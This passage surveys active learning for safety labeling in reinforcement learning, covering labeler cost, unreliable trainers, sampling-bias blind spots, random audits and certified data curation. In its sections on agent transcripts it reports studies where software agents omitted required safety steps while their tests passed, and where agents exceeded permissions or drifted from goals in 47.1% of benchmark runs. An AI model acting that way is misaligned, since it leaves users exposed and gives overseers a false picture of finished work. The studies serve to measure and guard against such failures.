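Getting extra opinions on borderline cases can take a lot of labelers' time. Suppose labelers misjudge 2% of ordinary drives and 20% of the borderline drives that a rule selects. If their errors are independent, it takes a majority vote of nine people to bring the error rate on borderline drives down to 2%. If the project demanded this accuracy, a rule that reduced the number of queries ninefold would save no human time.

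Borderline clips can still be worth labeling, because a label on an obvious clip may be quick and reliable but leave the cost model unchanged. To compare the two kinds of clip fairly, researchers would have to record how long labelers took on each clip and how often they agreed, including on a random sample of clips that the selection rule didn't choose.

### Trainers who are sometimes wrong

When several people label, a program can give more weight to the reliable ones. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines this with entropy-based selection. Each trainer judges whether the agent's action was right, and the program estimates the trainer's reliability C, the probability that that trainer's verdict is correct. It estimates C by comparing the trainers' verdicts with one another and with what the agent has learned from its own rewards, so it needs no answer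 key.

This method builds on a single-trainer method in which each approval multiplies an action's weight by C/(1 − C), where C is the probability that the trainer is right. An approval multiplies the weight by 9 if the trainer is right 90% of the time, and by 1.5 if the trainer is right 60% of the time. If the trainer is right only 30% of the time, an approval multiplies the weight by 0.43, so it counts against the action. Feedback from a trainer who is usually wrong is therefore still informative, as long as the program sets C below 0.5 for that trainer.

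The experiments included four simulated trainers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The researchers first trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning to stand in for an expert, then corrupted its answers to match each reliability. The most safety-relevant task was controlling blood sugar in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The table shows the share of training time that three virtual patients spent in the healthy range, averaged over five runs.

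| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on the most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback of any kind accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing by entropy adds another 5 to 8 percentage points. The benefit of choosing by entropy depended on how many good solutions a task had. The researchers compared the area under the learning curves on four versions of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice. By this measure, entropy selection beat random selection by 6% on an open map with many routes and by 38% on the most constrained map, where the agent had to pass through particular gaps. The researchers suggest that when many actions are acceptable, high entropy may only mean that several are equally good.

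These results show that entropy selection can work with unreliable trainers, but the simulation gives each trainer the same error rate in every situation. The trainer with a reliability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten whether the choice is obvious or nearly impossible. Real trainers would probably make more mistakes on the actions that the entropy rule selects. A better simulation could give a trainer, for example, a reliability of 0.95 on easy actions and 0.6 on close ones. If random selection then did as well as entropy selection, that would show that the advantage in the table depends on trainers being equally reliable on easy and close actions.

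The simulation also leaves out response times, fatigue and shared biases. The researchers acknowledge that real people could bias the agent, and they leave collecting human data to future work.

### Context and waiting

A labeler may need to see much more than the moment a rule selects. Saunders and colleagues note that just before an agent loses a point in Pong, it's often too late to prevent the loss, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. They avoided the problem by choosing catastrophes that the agent could still prevent at the last moment. In driving, a clip of a collision may begin after the driver has already entered the bend too fast. The labeler would correctly mark the clip "unsafe", but the label would be attached to the braking rather than to the driver's speed entering the bend.

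Some failures aren't visible in any single action. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for safety steps that software agents built on language models should have taken but didn't. In one example, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a web application's login page. Its tests passed, but it never added a server check to reject expired sessions, so old login cookies kept working. A labeler who saw only the agent's edits to the login code could approve every one. To find the omission, the labeler needs to see the original task and the whole run.

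A project that adds context to each query should count the extra watching time. If a rule selects a two-second event and the labeler also watches the 20 seconds before it and the 8 seconds after it, the query takes 30 seconds to watch, as long as a whole thousand-step drive in the earlier calculations. Asking about short segments makes the labels more precise, but it may not save the labeler time.

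When training and labeling alternate, labelers also spend time waiting. In the earlier example of 2,000 queries over 300 rounds, each round has about seven clips, which take less than four minutes to label. If the computer trains for an hour between rounds and can't resume until the labels are in, an eight-hour working day covers about eight rounds. Collecting 18 hours of labeling then takes more than seven weeks. ReQueST's long computing time, described earlier, had the same effect.

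A project can avoid waiting for labelers by letting the agent keep training overnight with the old cost model, but the agent's behavior then moves further from what the labels cover before anyone looks at it again. Rules that concentrate their queries early in training, as novelty sampling does, make better use of a labeler hired for a few full days.

### Text classifiers, where people label at scale

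Companies that moderate text pay people to label large amounts of it. These companies can select from existing messages, and a labeler can often judge a message in seconds. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation system for sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI used active learning to capture rare events, gave labelers detailed instructions and checked the quality of their labels.

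Finding rare events is a different goal from reducing the number of labels. Suppose one message in 1,000 encourages self-harm. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten examples. If a rule selects messages of which one in 20 encourages self-harm, labeling 10,000 of those would yield about 500 examples, 50 times as many. Markov and colleagues report that their approach produces better classifiers than off-the-shelf models. That comparison covers the whole system, including its categories and quality control, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

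Google Research (2025) made a much larger claim about savings in a post of August 7, 2025, titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. It concerned a classifier for unsafe advertisements and a reduction from about 100,000 training labels to fewer than 500. A blog summary by joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, gives the procedure:

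1. A language model labels a large pool of examples after seeing few or no examples of correct labels.
2. A clustering program groups similar examples and finds places where those labeled positive overlap with those labeled negative.
3. Human experts label only examples from these overlaps.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels, looks for new overlaps and repeats the process, while tracking how well the model agrees with the experts.

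The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Suppose an expert marks 5 of 100 ads unsafe, and a model also marks 5, including 3 of the expert's. They agree on 96 ads, but two people who each picked 5 ads at random would agree on about 90.5, so kappa is only 0.58. A model that called every ad safe would agree with the expert 95% of the time but have a kappa of zero, so kappa is a much better measure than accuracy when unsafe items are rare.

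The result also depended on the model. KOCPC's *Google releases optimization method that can reduce the amount of data needed* (2025) reports that a larger model improved by 55–65% with the small set of labels, while a smaller one performed about the same. The small set saved labeling in both cases, because it did at least as well as the large one. But a relative improvement doesn't show how many unsafe ads the model still misses. A 55% gain could take kappa from 0.2 to 0.31 or from 0.5 to 0.78.

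The claim is weak evidence for the effect of selection alone, for two reasons. First, going from 100,000 labels to 500 is a 200-fold reduction, so the 10,000-fold figure in the title must come from a different comparison. Second, the small set contained experts' labels, but experts probably didn't label all 100,000 examples in the large one. If they didn't, the comparison changed both who labeled the examples and which examples they labeled. Having the same experts label 500 randomly chosen ads would separate the two effects.

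If an expert's label costs 20 times as much as an ordinary labeler's, using 200 times fewer labels cuts the cost tenfold. The comparison suggests that a few careful labels on confusing cases can be worth more than many hasty ones. The starting point is favorable, however, because a language model can sort ads sensibly before any expert has labeled one.

### Choosing agent transcripts for review

Language-model agents leave transcripts, which record each action and its result. Reading one can take far longer than reading an ad, so researchers often have another model read the transcripts first. Feng and colleagues did this to build a benchmark of omitted safety steps, which they call unfulfilled obligations:

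1. They ran agents based on four language models on 1,000 software tasks and kept 5,684 valid transcripts.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the four models, searched these for runs that might contain an omission. It then listed the omissions in the ones it kept, with supporting evidence.
3. For each task with a selected run, they reran the agent until the model found a run without omissions.
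4. This gave 180 candidates with omissions and 180 without. Two experienced software engineers independently checked and corrected all 360 against the task and the full transcript.
5. The engineers discussed their disagreements and discarded ambiguous cases, which left 240 transcripts, half of them with omissions.

Before their discussion, the engineers agreed on the complete list of omissions in 82.2% of cases. This measure is strict, because the final transcripts with omissions contained 2.83 on average and a single missed omission counts as disagreement. We can't tell from this rate whether the filter selected harder cases, because there is no matching figure for random transcripts. A third of the candidates didn't reach the benchmark, though some of these may have been clear cases whose matched partner was ambiguous. Either way, a budget based on the 240 finished transcripts would underestimate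 the engineers' work by a third.

The filter made it practical to build a balanced test, but this doesn't show that an equally good classifier can be trained with fewer human labels. Reviewing 360 transcripts is not a 94% saving over labeling 5,684, because the 180 candidates without omissions came from reruns, so the 360 are not a subset of the 5,684. Nor did anyone label a random selection of transcripts for comparison. The reviewed transcripts were used to test models, while Feng and colleagues trained their guard model (a model that checks what an agent does) on 40,000 synthetic examples.

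To measure a saving, researchers would have to train two guard models in the same way, one on filtered transcripts and one on randomly chosen transcripts, with people labeling both sets. The test transcripts would have to be chosen without the filter, because otherwise they would contain only the kinds of omission that the filter can find. The best existing model that Feng and colleagues tested found just 48.97% of the omissions in the benchmark.

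A filter can also fill the review queue with whichever problem is most common. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* by balancing their test scenarios across 16 types of risk, such as exceeding permissions or drifting from the original goal. For each type, experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model generated 100 more. The team then used automated scoring and rules to select 60 of the 100, limiting how many came from similar settings, and experts checked a sample. This gave 67 scenarios per type, or 1,072 in total.

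Jia and colleagues set quotas for the scenarios they ran agents in, but a review team could set the same kind of quota for transcripts of completed runs. The quota would guarantee attention to rare risks, provided that someone had listed them, but it would also make the reviewed sample unrepresentative. Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of the runs in the balanced scenarios, but that rate comes from a test with equal shares of 16 risks and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

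A third design sends people only the cases that models can't settle. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had two language models independently label 9,203 actions proposed by agents as execute, ask the user, or refuse. The authors chose the label when the models disagreed. They also checked all 1,436 actions in the test set, where they report 92% human agreement. The full check can catch cases where both models chose the same wrong label. The authors would not have seen such cases in the 7,767 training examples, because there they reviewed only disagreements.

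The labels here also depend heavily on context. Some examples include a short profile of the user, and the label for the same action can change from "execute" to "ask" if the profile describes someone who wants to confirm anything irreversible. Labelers therefore need to see the profile as well as the action to answer correctly.

Chen and colleagues used these labels to train a guard model that decides when to involve a person while the agent is working. The guard gives a probability to each of the three options. If "refuse" is the most likely, it blocks the action. Otherwise, it compares the other two:

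$$q=\frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}}+p_{\text{ask}}}$$

The guard lets the action go ahead if q reaches a threshold and asks the user otherwise. With probabilities of 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse", q is 0.67, so the guard would ask at the paper's main threshold of 0.68. A designer can raise the threshold for riskier services. The best balance between the two kinds of error was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

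At the main threshold, the guard asked for confirmation on 5.05% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. On an email service it had not seen in training, these rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. About a third of the test actions needed confirmation, which is probably far more than in everyday use. Suppose only 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions need it. At the first pair of error rates, the guard would ask about roughly 50 of the 990 routine actions and at most 10 of the others, so about five in six questions would be unnecessary.

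Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions teach users to approve everything, including the most consequential actions. A labeler who has just approved 50 harmless clips in a row could develop the same habit. A selection rule that finds more real danger could improve the quality of the labels as well as their number, because labelers would have a reason to keep paying attention.

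## Danger that no query reaches

Even an attentive labeler can judge only what the selection rule picks. A blind spot is unsafe behavior that the rule never picks, so no label ever corrects the cost model's mistake about it. Take a car that overtakes dangerously in fog. The labeler may never see this for one of three reasons:

- **The agent never does it in training.** If every training drive takes place in clear weather, the pool contains no foggy overtakes.
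- **The rule ranks it too low.** The pool contains foggy overtakes, but the cost model is confident that they are safe, so other drives always score higher.
- **The rule counts it as already covered.** The labeler has approved similar overtakes in clear weather, and the program treats the foggy ones as repeats.

Labeling more of the pool will eventually reveal foggy overtakes if it contains any, provided the same selection rule doesn't choose all the extra examples. If it contains none, even labeling the entire pool won't reveal the danger, which will first appear when the car drives in fog after training.

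### An unsafe pocket below the threshold

In the halving example from the section on disagreement, positions ran from 0 to 1, and every position above an unknown threshold was unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and there is also an unsafe pocket from 0.20 to 0.22. The halving program assumes that only a threshold exists. It queries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688, 0.719, 0.703 and 0.695, which narrows the threshold to between 0.695 and 0.703.

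That conclusion and all the labels are correct. But no query came closer to the pocket than 0.5, and further halving would only produce more queries near 0.70. The program therefore rates the pocket safe, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Random labels each have a 2% chance of landing in the pocket. The chance that at least one of 200 does so is

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 0.98$$

On average, four of the 200 random labels land there. The seven halving queries would have been enough to find the threshold, but the random labels also test what halving assumes about the rest of the line.

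A query that lands in the pocket is useful only if the cost model can represent a pocket. If the program assumes a single threshold, no threshold fits both an "unsafe" label at 0.21 and a "safe" label at 0.5. If the label at 0.21 comes first, the program treats everything above 0.21 as unsafe and halves the wrong interval from then on. A neural network could learn the pocket, though four labels may not be enough to find its edges.

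The pocket covers 2% of positions, but the agent could spend much more than 2% of its time there if the reward is high. Labelers shown random samples of the agent's behavior would then see the pocket sooner.

### Which rules overlook a group

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show that sampling bias, in which the labeled examples no longer represent the whole, can leave a program wrong forever. Their program labels a few random examples, fits a threshold and then always queries the example closest to that threshold. The examples lie on a line in four groups, described here in terms of safety:

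| Group, from left to right | Share of examples | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Safe |
| 2 | 5% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 5% | Left half safe, right half unsafe |
| 4 | 45% | Unsafe |

The first few labels will probably all come from the two large groups, which puts the fitted threshold in group 3. Every later query then falls in group 3. The threshold settles in the middle of that group, so the program classifies group 2 as safe, and no number of further labels will fix the resulting 5% error. The best threshold, between groups 1 and 2, has an error of 2.5%.

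For safety, the difference is greater than the gap between these error rates. The program's errors (5%) are all missed dangers, while the best threshold's (2.5%) are all false alarms.

Starting with more random labels helps. Ten would miss group 2 about 60% of the time, while 59 would give a 95% chance of labeling at least one example from it. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the examples, the same chance requires about 3,000.

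The same thing can happen in two dimensions. In one example from *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023), a rule that queried the points with the smallest margin never found the boundary between a large cluster and a small one, because it had explored too little early on. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues write in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) that a classifier with such unexplored regions may perform poorly while seeming very confident.

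Rules that keep every plausible candidate avoid this problem. Dasgupta explains why in *Two faces of active learning*, using the same four groups. After a few labels from the two large groups, every threshold between them is still possible. These thresholds classify group 2 differently, so the program requests a label there. A version for noisy labels also adds the labels it can infer to the training data, to preserve the data's original distribution.

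This protection covers only dangers that some candidate rule can describe. In the pocket example, once the labeler approves any position above 0.22, every remaining threshold classifies the pocket as safe. The designer could add candidates with pockets, but then nearly the whole line would be in dispute again, as in the earlier example of short unsafe intervals. The table lists what each kind of rule can overlook even when the behavior is in the pool.

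| Selection rule | Danger it can overlook |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | One that the cost model confidently rates safe |
| Ensemble disagreement | One that all the models rate safe |
| Disagreement among all consistent rules | One that no candidate rule can describe |
| Possible harm | One whose probability or severity the model underestimates |
| Novelty | One in states that resemble labeled states |

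Hughes and colleagues argue that choosing labels by their value to a decision causes worse sampling bias than choosing them by uncertainty. The most valuable labels are often a subset of the most informative ones, so the queries cover an even narrower range of cases.

Sampling bias isn't always harmful. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) points to experiments in which uncertainty sampling on part of the data gave a lower error than random sampling on all of it. The paper attributes this to uncertainty sampling approximately minimizing the share of misclassified examples, while ordinary training minimizes a smoother substitute. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one uncertainty-based method reaches the optimal predictor for linear models.

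Both results can hold even when a method never queries the dangerous positions. In the pocket example, the optimal threshold is wrong on 2% of positions, all of them in the pocket, so a method can find that threshold without querying the pocket.

### Does a missed danger expose itself?

Chirra and colleagues give a reason to worry less about missed dangers than about false alarms. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the agent became overly cautious. They suggest this happened because the cost model forgot old labels and the agent then avoided the regions the model wrongly flagged. They argue that the opposite error corrects itself, because if the model underestimates the cost of a region, the agent goes there and receives feedback.

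The experiment is consistent with the argument about overestimated costs, which Chirra and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, but it doesn't separate the effect of avoidance from that of forgetting. It also didn't test what happens after an underestimate. The argument has a gap there, because a visit produces feedback only if the selection rule sends that trajectory to the labeler.

Under novelty sampling, a dangerous behavior may never reach the labeler. Suppose the labeler has approved several overtakes, and a later policy pulls out when the oncoming car is closer. The new maneuver takes 15 steps, but because SimHash groups similar states, 12 of them share codes with the approved overtakes. The rest of the drive is routine, so the drive has only three novel states. That is below the threshold of 20, and the drive goes unlabeled. Unlabeled drives don't change the counts, so the next such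 drive also has three novel states. The agent could overtake this way in every drive of every round without triggering a query.

The argument holds for random selection, under which the labeler is more likely to see a dangerous maneuver if the agent uses it more often. Suppose 5 of the 50 drives in a round contain the dangerous overtake, and the project labels seven drives at random. The labeler has a 55% chance of seeing the overtake in that round and a 98% chance within five rounds. If the agent comes to favor the overtake and uses it in 25 of the 50 drives, the chance in a single round is over 99%. Repeated visits to the same states don't make a label more likely under novelty sampling, or under uncertainty sampling if the cost model predicts with high confidence that the overtake is safe.

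The theory behind RLSF seems to rule out missed dangers only in states that labelers have judged. For an unlabeled state, the neural network estimates a value based on other states, and that estimate can be too favorable.

RLSF's benchmark results don't suggest a widespread problem. In five of the tasks that allow no violations, the trained agents violated the constraint on at most 0.54% of steps, and in Point Circle they did so on 1.9%. But these tasks are an easier test than ones with a small pocket of danger. Their dangers are broad and simple, such as everything beyond a line or above a speed, so any agent that misbehaves is likely to run into them.

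A scripted labeler makes such a test easy. The researchers could take a partly trained agent, change the stored labels for one small unsafe region to "safe", and leave the state counts unchanged. They could then continue training with each selection rule and count the rounds until the region gets a correct label.

### Keeping some queries random

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random queries. The table shows what reserving different shares of 200 labels would achieve, for the pocket in the earlier example and for one 20 times smaller.

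| Random share | Random labels | Chance of hitting a 2% pocket | Chance of hitting a 0.1% pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 25% | 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 50% | 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 100% | 200 | 98% | 18% |

The chance of hitting a pocket depends on the number of random labels, not their share. If a project added seven random queries to its seven halving queries, half its labels would be random, but it would have only a 13% chance of hitting the larger pocket.

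Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, make one random "background" query for every targeted one. They do this because, without assumptions about how labels vary, the correct label can change within an arbitrarily small neighborhood, so a program can never be sure it has the right label for a place. The even split uses half the labeling budget on background queries, but if either kind of query turns out to be useless, the other still gets half the labels.

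The program can also make every query partly random by picking each behavior with a probability proportional to its score, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. *Dirichlet Active Learning* discusses this as a remedy for its overlooked cluster. The margin rule's highest scores stayed on the right-hand side throughout, but proportional selection would also have queried the left.

In *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, Hsu and Langford select examples by usefulness and correct for the uneven sampling with importance weighting. If the program picks an example with probability p, its label counts 1/p times in training. Suppose the program has a 50% chance of picking a near-collision and a 1% chance of picking a routine-looking overtake. The near-collision's label would count twice and the overtake's 100 times, to represent all the similar overtakes that nobody judged.

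The drawback is that a few labels can dominate training. A labeling mistake on the overtake does 50 times as much damage as one on the near-collision. A small chance of selection also protects only against dangers that recur often. If an unsafe overtake with a 1% chance of selection appears 300 times in the pool, the labeler has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears ten times, the chance is about 10%.

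### Sorting behavior into groups first

Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to cluster the examples before choosing any. Their algorithm arranges the pool in a tree, in which each cluster splits into smaller ones, and works as follows:

1. It starts with one cluster that contains everything and requests labels for random examples from it.
2. If the labels are mixed, and the cluster's branches look more uniform than the whole, it replaces the cluster with its branches.
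3. It picks the next cluster to query with a probability proportional to the cluster's size times an upper estimate of its error rate. The example within the cluster is always random.
4. When the budget runs out, every example gets the majority label of its cluster.

The program queries mixed clusters more often, but never rules out a cluster. After 300 labels, all of them "safe", a cluster's unsafe share could still plausibly be 1%. That cluster would get about one query for every 50 in an evenly mixed cluster of the same size. If the pool divides into a few nearly uniform clusters, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the number of clusters, however many examples they contain.

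This approach does worse than random selection when the mixed cluster can't be broken into purer ones. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two equally large clusters, one with a 5% minority and one split evenly. The program queries the evenly split cluster ten times as often. If that cluster is mixed at every level, like the lane change that divides labelers, those queries achieve nothing. Meanwhile, the 5% minority in the other cluster might be a separate group that a few more labels would have isolated.

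The majority rule in step 4 is another risk for safety labels. If the pocket belongs to a cluster that covers positions 0 to 0.70, only 3% of the cluster is unsafe. Even if a random query lands in the pocket, the rule would still label the whole cluster "safe" unless a branch of the tree isolates the pocket. A cautious designer could send any cluster with even one "unsafe" label for closer inspection.

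Hassan and Alikhani's method, D-CALM, combines clustering with uncertainty. It divides the texts into ten clusters, estimates the classifier's error rate in each and distributes the queries in proportion to those rates. It then splits each cluster into as many parts as it has queries and takes the most uncertain text from each part.

The D-CALM paper compares D-CALM with plain uncertainty sampling and random selection on eight datasets with five label budgets each, for 40 comparisons. With a pretrained language model as the classifier, D-CALM beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 and random selection in 33. With a simpler classifier, it beat uncertainty sampling in 30 and random selection in 26. Results for different budgets on the same dataset are related, so this is weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. Plain uncertainty sampling occasionally failed badly, while D-CALM's results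 were generally steadier.

D-CALM estimates the error rates from a separate labeled set. In these experiments, that set contained at least 500 texts, while the method used only 100 to 300 training labels. A project that had to pay for the separate set would spend most of its budget there. The method can also create a new blind spot. If the separate set contains no errors in some cluster, the formula gives that cluster no queries.

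Dasgupta and Freund use overlapping regions instead of separate clusters. A region with an even mix of labels could be ambiguous throughout, or it could contain a clearly safe part next to a clearly unsafe one. More labels help only in the second case, so the program targets what the paper calls "known unknowns", examples that belong to both a mostly safe region and a mostly unsafe one. The lane change that divides labelers wouldn't qualify, because no region around it has a clear majority.

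The pocket is at first an unknown unknown, because every region sampled so far looks safe. A region from 0.10 to 0.30 is only 10% unsafe, so it still counts as safe. A region from 0.195 to 0.225 is two-thirds unsafe and would reveal the pocket, but the program needs enough labels from that region first. The background queries provide these labels gradually.

The proof requires about 8,100 labels per region to detect a split of 75 to 25 in any of 1,000 regions with a 10% chance of failure. A real project could probably manage with far fewer, but it would lose the guarantee.

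### Looking for failures on purpose

If the agent never shows a dangerous behavior, neither random queries nor clustering can find it, because both select only from what the agent has already done. The designer has to create examples, such as by starting the agent next to a hazard, as in *Look Before You Leap*, or by generating imaginary scenes for the labeler, as ReQueST does. The designer can also train a second agent to find behavior with high reward and low predicted cost, then have people judge what it finds.

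When the space is small, a systematic search beats random labels. In the pocket example, 50 evenly spaced queries, one every 0.02, are certain to hit the pocket, whereas 200 random ones miss it 2% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of variables. If safety depended on five variables and the pocket were 0.02 wide in each, a grid with the same spacing would need 50⁵ queries, or about 312 million. A real search therefore needs hints about where to look, such as accident reports or the designer's suspicions, and it will tend to find kinds of failure that someone already had in mind.

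A search can't show how common failures are. If testers find ten unsafe overtakes after looking hard for them, the agent might make one every ten drives or one every million. If they find none, the agent may be safe, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. The invented scenes also have to be realistic, since labels on situations that never occur can make the agent more cautious for no benefit.

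### What a random audit can rule out

A random audit estimates how much danger the selection rule missed. The labeler judges trajectories drawn uniformly at random from the agent's current behavior. If none of n trajectories is unsafe, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 300 labeled trajectories finds none unsafe, the upper bound p on the unsafe rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the audit would find no unsafe trajectories less than 5% of the time. If the audit finds one, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

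An upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because an agent that drives 15,000 trajectories could still cause 150 unsafe ones. The table shows how many random labels give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a rarer danger. The hours assume 30 seconds to watch each trajectory and two seconds to answer, as before.

| Share of trajectories with the danger | Random labels needed | Hours of labeling |
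|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 270 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2,700 |

Most projects can manage an audit of 300 trajectories. Checking for a 1-in-10,000 danger takes about 30,000 labels, or seven weeks of full-time work. A selection rule can't reduce this number because the calculation depends on random draws.

The labels that the rule has already collected don't give a reliable measure of the classifier's accuracy. Kottke and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping classes on a line, where the best classifier is right about 93% of the time overall but only 57% of the time at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary. Testing it mostly on labels from near the boundary makes it look much worse than it is, while testing it mostly on labels from far away makes it look better. Kottke and colleagues tried several existing ways of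 estimating accuracy from actively chosen labels and found none reliable, even on this simple problem.

Importance weights can correct the estimate if every trajectory had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Rules that take only the top-scoring trajectories, or only those above a threshold, don't meet this condition. The trajectories they exclude have no chance of selection, so each would need a weight of 1/0.

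For a safety project, extra labels for evaluation seem worth collecting, because the alternative is to trust a cost model whose blind spots don't show up in its own training data. Kottke and colleagues consider collecting them counterproductive, since active learning is supposed to save labels. The labels can be added to the training data after the audit, but the next audit will then need new ones.

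An audit has limits besides its size. Its result applies only to the policy that produced the trajectories, so further training can make it outdated. It also applies only to the conditions in which that policy ran, so a clean audit in clear weather doesn't cover fog. The result also depends on labelers noticing the danger. If they recognize only 80% of unsafe trajectories, a clean audit of 300 puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 1.25%, not 1%. Finally, the audit ignores severity, so it counts a scraped cone the same as an injured cyclist.

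### A certificate for recorded data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, a paper from September 2026, Haroon and Fleming use a random audit to certify training data. As described earlier, a filter selects apparently safe trajectories from a pool of recordings, and an agent learns to imitate them. The audit sets how strict the filter must be:

1. The filter scores every trajectory in the pool. It has learned what to look for from comparisons between short segments.
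2. A labeler judges 200 trajectories drawn uniformly at random from the whole pool and marks each one unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget.
3. The program starts with the 15% of trajectories that have the highest scores. It tests whether the labels rule out an unsafe share above α, which is 25% in the main experiments.
4. If the selection passes, the program loosens the filter a little and tests again. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.
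5. If even the first selection fails, the program refuses to certify anything. It returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The chance that this procedure certifies a selection with an unsafe share above α is at most δ, which is set to 10% in the experiments. The guarantee holds however bad the filter is, because the random labels are not used to train it. A poor filter only makes the procedure refuse more often.

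The first test relies on only about 30 labels, because that is how many of the 200 audited trajectories fall within the top 15%. It passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. The chance of passing is about 82% if the true unsafe share is 10%, but only about 26% if the share is 20%, which is still within the target. The procedure therefore often rejects selections that meet the target.

With these settings, it certified selections on four of fifteen simulated tasks. It certified almost nothing at a stricter target of 10% unsafe, and nothing at 5%. More labels help only if the filter can find a safe enough selection. On Point Goal, 200 labels lead to a certificate about two times in three, and 360 would raise that to nine in ten. If more than 25% of even the highest-scoring trajectories are unsafe, no number of labels makes a certificate likely.

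Haroon and Fleming checked the guarantee by repeating the audit 2,000 times in each of many settings. False certificates appeared in at most 7.8% of audits, but that percentage includes audits that end in refusal. On Ant, the procedure certified in fewer than 1% of audits, and all of those certificates were false. They therefore suggest reporting how often the procedure would certify. Dividing δ by that rate gives an upper bound on the share of certificates that are false. For Point Goal, the bound is 0.10/0.66, or about 15%.

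The certificate covers the selected data, not the policy that learns from them. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% target, though the procedure had not certified them. The resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20, with large differences between runs. Even a baseline that imitated only trajectories within the budget exceeded it on three of twenty tasks. Small errors in imitation can take an agent into situations that the recordings don't contain. A missing certificate doesn't mean the policy is unsafe, since the policies stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, and most of those twelve had no certificate.

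The guarantee also applies only to the existing pool. If no recording contains a foggy overtake, a certificate doesn't cover how the agent will overtake in fog. The labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's true cost function, so the guarantee hasn't been tested with people who overlook violations.

Haroon and Fleming tested the policy itself by running it and checking whether each new episode exceeded the budget. Pooling the results over all fifteen tasks, they calculated an upper bound of 22.4% on the share of episodes that did, compared with 62.7% for agents that imitated the whole pool. This is a stronger claim about the policy than the certificate provides, but establishing it requires letting the agent act first.
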